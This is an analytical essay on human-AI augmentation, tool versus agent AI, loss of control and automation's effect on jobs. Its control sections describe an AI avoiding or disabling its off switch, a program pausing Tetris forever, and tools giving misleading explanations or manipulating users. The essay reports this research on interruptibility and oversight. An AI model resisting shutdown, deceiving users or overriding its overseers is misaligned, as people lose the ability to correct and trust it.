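Cowen already had doubts in November 2013, when he listed what a person could still do for a chess program in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* A person could stop the program wasting time on poor lines, manage its clock, and set traps in the opening for the opponent's program. Most valuably, a person could notice where several programs disagreed and have them analyze those positions more deeply. But all this takes time. Drawing on a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, Cowen wrote that the best human-computer teams were still better than computers alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but that this might no longer be true. In games of a minute or less, people had not helped for some time.

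Cowen expected even very talented people to go from contributing to adding nothing, or making the result worse. As an example outside chess, he imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans for thirteen years and then one day no longer improves the results. Cowen said that his propositions needed systematic testing, and a forum discussion is weak evidence. Still, he was one of the story's best-known promoters, and he had publicly questioned it three years before Palmer used it. Business Insider brought his post to a business audience. In the spring of 2017, around the time of IBM's anniversary article, a computer playing alone won a freestyle chess tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-led team came third.

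Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about a move and may use any program they like. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation, show how the world championship finals changed as programs improved:

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
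| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The small fall in the share of draws at the end is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd final and, according to The Spectator Australia, seems to have forfeited nearly all of those. The 120 games without him produced only one ordinary decisive result. Jon Edwards, the new champion, won two games, one against this player and one because another opponent apparently entered the wrong move by mistake. By August 2026, players had finished 54 percent of the games in the 34th final, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at around 98 percent in many tournaments and describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between draws.

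In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes the change from a player's point of view. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had found before the game. The move appeared to lose a piece, and the engines of the time did not search far enough ahead to find that it won. A few years later, in the world final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He changed plans but still drew. He blames the draw on the new engines, which use neural networks. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he still saw a role for people in choosing positions that allow such slow manoeuvring, even when the engine rates them as exactly equal.

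The draws show that differences between human players, which once decided most games, now decide almost none. They don't prove that people contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw, in which case even a useful human partner could not beat a good engine. Licklider expected the partnership he described between people and computers to be temporary, and in chess it seems to have been.

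### What controlled experiments found

Chess is a poor guide to most work, which has no complete set of rules and often no agreed measure of success. Experiments on other tasks give a broader test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments, which each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, yielded 370 comparisons.

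Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two average scores in units of the scores' typical spread. On average, the teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better in each experiment, the person or the AI. So AI usually helped the person, but an employer who cared only about the measured result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

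The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the team outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Results also varied by type of task, with losses when teams had to choose between fixed options and gains when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain in creative tasks could not be distinguished from zero, but it clearly differed from the loss in decision tasks.

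Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. Both used the same design, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time in each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's results in both tasks, so a company could truthfully advertise it as augmentation in either case. But with hotel reviews, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

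In more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. IBM demonstrated this arrangement in 2016 with a doctor and Watson's ranked list of treatments. There can be good reasons for it even when it reduces accuracy, since the law may require a human decision, or people may need someone to hold responsible. The companies seldom distinguished these reasons from better performance.

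### When an override helps

A person who overrides a machine improves the result only if the overrides are right more often than the outputs they replace.

Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person reviews the answers and reverses 20 of them. If 12 of those were wrong and 8 were right, the person corrects 12 mistakes and introduces 8, and the total rises to 84. Choosing the 20 at random would normally mean reversing 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and the total would fall to 68. For any number of questions:

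*team's accuracy = machine's accuracy + share overridden × (accuracy of the overrides − accuracy of the outputs they replaced)*

Now suppose a new version of the program gets 95 right, and the person still reverses 20 answers. Even if these include all five of the program's mistakes, the other 15 were correct, so the total falls to 85. If the person would have got 70 right alone, the team is 15 points better than the person and 10 points worse than the program alone. The person is no less skilled than before and has caught every error, but now needs to intervene much less often.

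In 2016 people were still better than machines at most professional work, and in the later experiments teams gained when the person was better than the machine. Executives therefore had a reasonable case for saying that AI augmented people at the time, although IBM had not shown that Watson improved cancer treatment. They had a much weaker case that this would last, because they were also promising to keep improving the machines.

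A person can improve on the results of a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes and someone, or some rule, can tell which answer to use. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on how closely the partners' errors coincide and how reliably each partner's confidence indicates a correct answer.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were significantly more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone, because people and models tended to make mistakes on different cases. But the researchers combined separate diagnoses, whereas a doctor who reads a model's answer and decides whether to accept it may adopt the model's mistake or reject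 its correct answer. The study also used written cases, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

### Newer systems

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was older than today's chatbots, so its findings might have gone out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, much the same pattern as before. AI agents did most of the searching and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong.

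The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. Researchers, like the companies, have mostly asked whether AI improves people's performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports "synergy" of 16 to 24 percentage points, but this is the improvement over people working alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. The paper also reports that people improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In a second set of data, where the AI gave one-way advice, people did not improve on the questions it got wrong.

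Kasparov's emphasis on process has held up better than his belief that teams would always win. In the 2026 update, teams did better against both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that experiments are needed to show whether dividing the work caused the gain. A hospital might divide the work by letting a program clear the plainly normal scans and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist, who would then no longer have the final say on every scan.

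## Does calling AI a tool under human control answer the argument about losing control?

Someone might accept slightly worse results from a human–machine team as the price of keeping people in control. The companies promised that control but seldom argued for it. IBM came closest in its principles of January 2017, which contain the makings of an argument:

1. AI systems do not have consciousness or independent agency, and will not acquire them.
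2. They will instead become part of processes, products and services that people run.
3. Therefore people will stay in control of them.

Calling AI a tool answers the argument only if two further assumptions are true: that only a conscious or independent machine could escape control, and that whoever runs a process controls the machines inside it. Both are weak. Consciousness is irrelevant, and although independence does matter, designers can choose to build it, so no company can guarantee that others won't. As for the second assumption, people already run processes that they can't always stop in time.

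### Consciousness

Nate Soares of MIRI described to the White House a worry that AI would pursue its goals too well, which it could do without being conscious. The US Chamber of Commerce took the worry to be about sentience, but its reply, which MIRI reprints, also offered the more general reassurance that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit".

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, mentions a program that learned to play Tetris and found it could avoid losing by pausing the game forever. The program had no will of its own, and it operated entirely within the parameters that humans had permitted, because pausing was an allowed move. The Chamber's description fits this program exactly, even though the program stopped playing the game people wanted it to play.

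IBM could therefore be right that its systems would never be conscious and still be wrong about control.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Agency is a more serious matter because the loss-of-control argument is about systems that act to achieve goals, and it would not apply to a machine that never did so. IBM gave little reason to expect that machines would remain without agency, but Holden Karnofsky had offered a reason in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

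Karnofsky divided a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given its data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code that acts. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives Watson as one example, which ran in "agent mode" on *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily list its best answers with a score for each.

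*Tools versus agents*, a discussion of the idea, gives the example of someone asking an AI to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both to the user, who would presumably notice the problem with killing all humans.

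Karnofsky was not proposing to lock a dangerous mind in a box. He thought a tool would have no aims for anyone to contain. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. He expected AGI to work like this by default, since practically all software could, and he thought a general-purpose tool might even help people solve the safety problem. He also had answers to three objections:

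- **Self-improvement.** People could use a tool to design a better tool, stop the process after a set number of rounds, and still have a tool at the end.
- **Gathering data.** A program that needs more data could recommend collecting it. People could let it collect some kinds by itself once they had seen that this worked.
- **The race for power.** Someone might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly stop to apply MIRI's theories, so the remedy was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

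The last answer, that the world needs security measures against people who build agents, is reasonable, but it doesn't support IBM's forecast that AI will never have independent agency. If those measures are needed, then agents are possible, and whether the forecast comes true depends on what people build.

### Objections to tool AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that displaying the result is the hard part. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a medical program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, no doctor can tell from the sequence that it will work. In both cases, the user has to trust the recommendation or do without it.

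Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the program would still have to select what to tell them, and its selection would depend on how it scores its explanations. If it scores them by how well things turn out, a misleading explanation that gets a good plan accepted scores higher than an accurate one that doesn't. One of Karnofsky's readers imagined a program that offers the prompt "press Enter for achieving peace". Two years later in this scenario, the only sound is crickets, apparently because no people are left.

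Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. A car's stability control adjusts the braking without waiting for the driver to agree, and factory robots also act without waiting for approval.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises related problems that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. A system that only answers questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones, or influence the world to make it easier to predict. A program good enough to solve very hard problems has to search through unusual plans, and some of those will be dangerous. People can also misuse a tool that works perfectly.

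These objections show that a tool could give disastrous advice, but Karnofsky had claimed only that tools would be far safer than agents. A tool could still be less dangerous than an agent, because a person who reads a plan before acting has at least one chance to notice what is wrong with it.

Branwen's own 2016 argument is harder for Karnofsky to answer because Branwen grants that tools may be safer but predicts that people will choose agents anyway. The argument is partly economic. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A competitor who removes the overseer has no such limit. Branwen also argues that customers would rather have a job done than get advice about it. They use Google Maps to get somewhere, so a car that drove them there would suit them better.

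The other part of Branwen's argument is about intelligence. He argues that a program learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. He adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. The proof also leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can do while it is learning.

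Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside the program, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. Karnofsky could accept all of those and still leave out the code that acts on the outside world. Branwen would reply that the boundary between internal choices and outside action is less clear than it looks, even for Google Maps. The program doesn't control any cars, but millions of drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it predicts and sometimes makes that traffic worse.

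He allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, gave the fullest defence of a future without all-purpose agents. He started from what people want AI for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. He argued that because no single job needs every ability, a large collection of separate services, each with a limited task, could do everything an AGI could, provided that one of the services developed new services.

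Drexler's best example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task starts with one text and ends with another. Engineers who make it translate better and more cheaply will remove whatever does not help it translate. Drexler wrote that the parts of a well-optimised system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

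Drexler also used one of Bostrom's ideas to challenge another. Bostrom had argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler pointed out that a highly intelligent system could therefore have a small goal with a deadline, which would give it little use for extra resources or a long life.

Drexler accepted the argument from competition where speed is critical, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, and agreed that machines will make those decisions. But he argued that leaders take time over strategy, like being in charge, and can benefit from a machine's judgement without giving up the final choice: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." This answers Branwen's argument when a decision takes weeks and the human part takes little of that time, but it is a weaker answer when thousands of small decisions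 add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might combine into something that behaves like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought people would probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many wanted to. He argued only that people could have nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without such agents and that this would be sensible, whereas IBM had predicted that it would happen.

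### Processes that people run

IBM expected AI to be "embedded" in the processes by which business and society function, rather than to have independent agency. But people can lose control of a process they own. The AAAI told the White House in 2016 that the main difficulties with control are speed and scale, because machines can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. It described an "arms race" for speed in financial trading and suggested that the government consider limits. The AAAI was worried about existing software, as it was sceptical about superintelligence.

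In August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending faulty orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its employees had the authority to switch the program off, but they did not work out what was wrong in time.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described a slower loss of control in his own reply to the White House. As systems become more effective and harder to understand, he wrote, "efficiency pressures" will lead people to depend on them and cede control to them. Embedding a machine in a process can add to this dependence. For example, a bank can easily turn off a program that suggests investments, but not the one that handles its customers' payments, because wages and rents would stop arriving.

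IBM's statement that AI "will and should remain within human control" promises an outcome without giving a method for achieving it or explaining when that method would work. The simplest candidate is an off switch. In a 1951 broadcast quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". By the time IBM published its principles, researchers had begun to study whether that would work on a machine that learns.

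### Safe interruptibility

On 1 June 2016, MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced a study by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute and with MIRI. Four weeks later, Schmidt and Thrun wrote in Fortune that Google was researching how to interrupt AI systems, probably referring to this study.

The study is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip is worth 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owner's priorities haven't changed. Another robot might similarly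 learn to disable its stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices, not as part of the task, the way rain is. A learner is "safely interruptible" if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Some standard methods already have this property. Q-learning bases its estimates on the best action available next, even if the robot did something else, so forced stops don't distort them. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, including a forced one, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change that makes Sarsa learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. A great ability to learn also doesn't by itself make a machine resist its operators. Orseau and Armstrong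 proved that an idealised agent can be safely interruptible even if it can learn to do well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

The proofs assume that the designers have given the robot the correct reward, whereas the loss-of-control argument starts with a badly written goal. They apply to the robot's behavior in the long run, and they allow it to ignore the stop button some of the time early on so that it can explore enough to learn its task.

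Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every kind of learner could be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. AI companies have since used policy gradient methods to train chatbots and agents.

### The off-switch game

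In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues analysed a game involving a robot that can work out in advance what its off switch is for. Most cases lie between a robot that is quite unsure what people want and one that is certain.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of costing her 20. She knows which it is. The numbers are invented, but the structure is that of *The Off-Switch Game*:

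| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and let her decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting her decide is best because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general:

*gain from asking = average of the better of (the action's value, 0) − the better of (the action's average value, 0)*

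Here the gain is 6 − 0 = 6. The gain can never be negative if she always decides correctly, for the same reason that free and accurate information never hurts someone making a choice.

Now suppose the robot is 98 percent sure that the action is good. Acting without asking is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8, so the gain from asking shrinks to 0.4. If the owner also makes the wrong decision one time in ten, asking is worth only about 8.8, and the robot does better by acting without asking. At the original odds, asking the same owner would still be the better choice, with a value of 4.6. With these payoffs and this error rate, the robot stops deferring once it is about 95 percent sure.

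The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, and it knows that it is unsure what that is.
- Its uncertainty is accurate. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and one that doubts everything is useless.
- The person knows what she wants and usually decides accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing, and she is the only source of information. A robot that could learn her wishes elsewhere might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

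*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the simpler patterns in the original were "typically not realistic".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot should sometimes override a person. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, the robot defers because the person has information it lacks, and this advantage shrinks as machines get better at predicting what people want and what will happen to them. An adult dealing with a superintelligence might be in the toddler's position. The model therefore makes a weaker case for human control over the machines that worried Bostrom than over machines that still have a lot to learn from people.

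Neither piece of research produced a finished mechanism. But both stated the conditions under which their methods work, so other researchers could look for cases where the methods fail, which they could not do with IBM's promise.

### Tools and agents today

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was at first a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it wrote text and its user decided what to do with it. Companies then added the step Karnofsky had proposed leaving out by letting the same kind of model run code, operate a web browser and keep going until it had finished a task. They now sell these agents to the public. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's argument had predicted that anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have it for an agent.

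Branwen used to think the possibility of a tool containing something like an agent was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind after seeing GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained only to predict text, imitate agents convincingly.

So far the market has developed as Branwen expected, and Karnofsky's view that general AI would be a tool by default has been a poor prediction. Drexler's record is mixed, because many agents do limited jobs and then stop, as he wanted, but one general model often does jobs he would have given to many specialised systems.

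The idea of AI as a controllable tool still has defenders. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They improve on the companies' version by naming methods of control, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and badly controlled systems to make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

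That is plausible where mistakes are visible and a company can recover from them, because customers and regulators have time to react. It is less convincing for a system that performs well until it does something nobody can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that much power, so they disagree with Bostrom largely about whether people will give AI that power.

Some of those most worried about catastrophe have also adopted the word "tool". Aguirre, who had warned the White House about the pressure to cede control, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the world should build "Tool AI" but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wanted governments to enforce this by limiting computing power. Companies in 2016 had called AI a tool to reassure people about where it was going, whereas Aguirre argued that people would get Tool AI only if they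 stopped companies from building the more dangerous systems.

In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, who had once suspected that complexity would limit machines as it limits humans, proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. This is close to Karnofsky's tool and faces the same commercial pressure. Bengio therefore also suggested using it to guard against harm from companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

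## Was augmentation an answer to the fear of losing jobs?

"Augmentation" is a weak reply to the loss-of-control argument, but it addresses the more ordinary worry that machines will take people's work. The dates and audiences of the companies' statements suggest that they usually had this worry in mind. It is harder to say whether the reply was true, because that depends on how customers use the machines and how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper.

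### How 47 percent of American jobs came to be "at risk"

The best-known number in the debate appeared in September 2013, more than seven months before Hawking's article in The Independent. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47 percent of US employment in occupations at high risk of "computerisation". They reached the figure in four steps:

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if not, and they picked only occupations they felt sure about.
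2. They named three kinds of work that machines did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and dealing with people. Nine measures from a US government job database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, showed how much of each an occupation required.
3. An algorithm learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
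4. They added up the jobs in occupations that scored above 0.7.

When Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, it scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the algorithm could reproduce the researchers' judgements, not that those judgements were right. The algorithm did class waiters as at risk, though the researchers had thought them safe. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the algorithm right, but Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

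Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They asked what was technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two", but many readers took their number as a forecast.

Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at individual workers, since people with the same job title may do different things. A 2016 working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share of highly automatable jobs at 9 percent. Two years later, another OECD paper put it at about 14 percent across 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

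Osborne and Frey objected that the 9 percent estimate used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a PhD looked safer from self-driving cars than a male colleague without one. They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain such a large gap. The headline figure also depends on the cut-off. The 2018 paper found that another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so a 50 percent cut-off would have raised its headline figure to 46 percent.

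### What the companies said about work, and to whom

Eric Schmidt spoke at a Financial Times event in New York the week after Hawking's article. Donnelly reports in *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns* that he called concerns about jobs normal but "to some degree misguided", conceded that the mechanical loom had caused "absolute dislocation", and said that wages go up when computers arrive. His evidence was that people who work with computers earn more than people who don't. This is weak support, because employers tend to give computers to people who already have better-paid jobs.

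Schmidt had become franker by March 2016, when he was in Seoul for AlphaGo's match. He said there was "no question" that people doing routine, repetitive tasks would be at risk, but that the technology "genuinely makes us all smarter" (Meyer (2016), in *Google’s Schmidt Sees AI Evolution As ‘Natural’ Despite Job Displacement*).

The first question to Satya Nadella at the Aspen Ideas Festival, the day after Slate published his essay on AI, was whether AI would eliminate jobs. He replied by asking how to create AI "to augment human capabilities". According to Huddleston and Murray (2016), in *CEO Daily*, he also expected "massive displacement", faster than in earlier industrial revolutions, and thought people would need "reskilling on a constant basis". His list of what designers should build in included "the ability to take back control", so his answer addressed the fear of losing control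 of AI as well as the fear of losing jobs.

President Obama told Wired in October 2016 that most people were not worrying about the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence. They were asking, "Well, is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" The companies' phrase about augmenting people was by then close to government policy. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), which quotes Obama's remark, names augmenting humanity "instead of replacing it" as one of three guiding ideas in the White House's reports that month.

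In December, the White House published another report, on AI and the economy. Emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) notes that the White House report cited both the 9 percent and the 47 percent estimates. The report calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. It recommended training and more help for people between jobs.

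Ginni Rometty wrote to Donald Trump six days after he won an election in which lost factory jobs had been a major theme. IBM's *An Open Letter to the President-Elect* (2016) proposes training for "new collar" jobs, which need particular skills but not always a degree, in fields such as cybersecurity and AI. She wrote that as many as a third of employees at some of IBM's American centres had no four-year degree. The letter recommends AI for infrastructure and mentions Watson's work for military veterans, but does not mention AI's dangers.

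In December Rometty promised to hire about 25,000 people in the United States over four years and spend $1 billion on training (Healthcare IT News, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty promises 25,000 'new collar' jobs*). A hiring target doesn't count the people who leave. Darrow (2016) pointed out in *IBM CEO Makes Case for ‘New Collar’ Jobs in Open Letter* that IBM had cut tens of thousands of jobs in recent years, and former employees told Darrow that the pledge whitewashed IBM's record of moving American jobs to cheaper countries.

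Rometty and Nadella shared a panel at Davos on 17 January 2017, the day IBM announced its principles. The World Economic Forum's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), gives one overarching principle, that technology "must augment, not replace, human capability and opportunity". Rometty said everybody would need retraining. Nadella asked whether people would share the gains from AI fairly, which augmentation alone does not ensure.

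In a letter to Congress that June, David Kenny rejected the views of "fearful prophets" who foresaw "massive job loss, or even an eventual AI 'overlord'". Kenny put jobs first and addressed them more fully, offering historical precedent and a policy on education. In the passages Gizmodo quotes, he answered the fear of an overlord mainly by citing IBM's experience of building AI. His audience was a new congressional group whose co-founder, John Delaney, hoped to base policy on facts instead of fears of widespread unemployment. Delaney also said that lawmakers think of *The Terminator* when they hear about AI (Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017)).

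The fear of losing jobs came first, and the companies spoke of augmentation most often to people concerned about jobs: professionals who might use the products, politicians and the press at Davos. Answering the fear of extinction was a secondary aim, though it explains some statements, such as IBM's prediction about consciousness and most of what Zuckerberg said about Musk. Dates and audiences are not enough to establish private motives, and a phrase that calmed both fears would have been useful whichever fear came first.

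### When a machine takes over one task

A machine can make every remaining worker more productive and still leave fewer of them, although the phrase "augment, not replace" makes augmentation and replacement sound like alternatives.

Suppose a translation takes ten hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $500, and customers buy 1,000 a year. That gives translators 10,000 hours of work. Software then takes over the first draft, which used to take four of the ten hours, at almost no cost. A translation now needs six hours and costs $300. If customers still bought 1,000, translators would have only 6,000 hours of work. But at the lower price, companies may decide to translate manuals they used to leave in English.

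Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If elasticity stays constant and the price reflects only the human hours, then:

*hours after ÷ hours before = (share of the work left to people)^(1 − elasticity)*

| Elasticity | Translations a year | Translators' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
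| 0.5 | about 1,290 | about 7,750 |
| 1 | about 1,670 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 2,780 | about 16,700 |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, and because all of it pays for translators' time, their hours don't change. The software augments translators in every row, but some lose work when the elasticity is below 1, and the profession grows when it is above 1.

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. Futurism's *IBM is Challenging Congress’s Apocalyptic Perceptions of AI* covers Kenny's letter, which used cash machines and bar-code scanners as examples of technology that had created jobs. The economist James Bessen, who had made the teller example well known, found that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, because machines handed out the cash. Because branches were now cheaper to run, banks opened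 43 percent more of them in cities. Together, the two changes would leave about 93 percent as many urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43), so the extra branches made up for nearly all of the loss. Looser rules on where banks could open branches also helped. Across the country, the number of tellers rose slightly, and their work shifted towards selling loans and advising customers.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. Cash machines had taken over one task in the branch, but phones removed most reasons to visit, so banks closed branches. The US had about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The decline was well under way when Kenny wrote to Congress. Cheaper branches had protected tellers only while customers needed branches, and more demand doesn't help workers once machines do the whole job.

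### Who chooses between augmenting and automating?

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped spread the story of the chess amateurs, made a fuller case for augmentation in a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap". He asked readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had free pottery, tunics and cart repairs, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the later rise in living standards, he argued, came from people doing things nobody could do before.

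Brynjolfsson's second point is that workers whom a machine complements remain necessary and can bargain for a share of what it produces. If the machine merely copies them, they are trapped, because they lose that bargaining power and with it the political influence they would need to change their situation. He thought engineers, managers and lawmakers all had too strong an incentive to automate.

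The economists Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Pascual Restrepo had been making a related argument that technology has no fixed direction. In their view, firms choose whether to develop machines that replace workers or machines that create new tasks for them, and taxes and management fashions affect that choice.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" automation, which replaces people without being much better or cheaper, and so may reduce employment more than a highly productive machine would. In the translation example, suppose the drafting software costs $190 and replaces $200 worth of work. The price falls only from $500 to $490, which gives customers little reason to buy more. Even with an elasticity of 2, translators end up with about 6,250 hours of work.

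If they are right, IBM's promise covered only part of the decision about jobs. IBM could design Watson to advise people, but a client could use that advice to run a department with half the staff. Zillman similarly noted at Davos that Rometty's assurances would hold everywhere only if other companies shared her outlook.

### The robot tax

In a February 2017 interview with Quartz, Bill Gates proposed changing the incentive to automate by taxing robots. He said a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, and "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). The tax would slow automation for a while and pay for other kinds of employment, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*.

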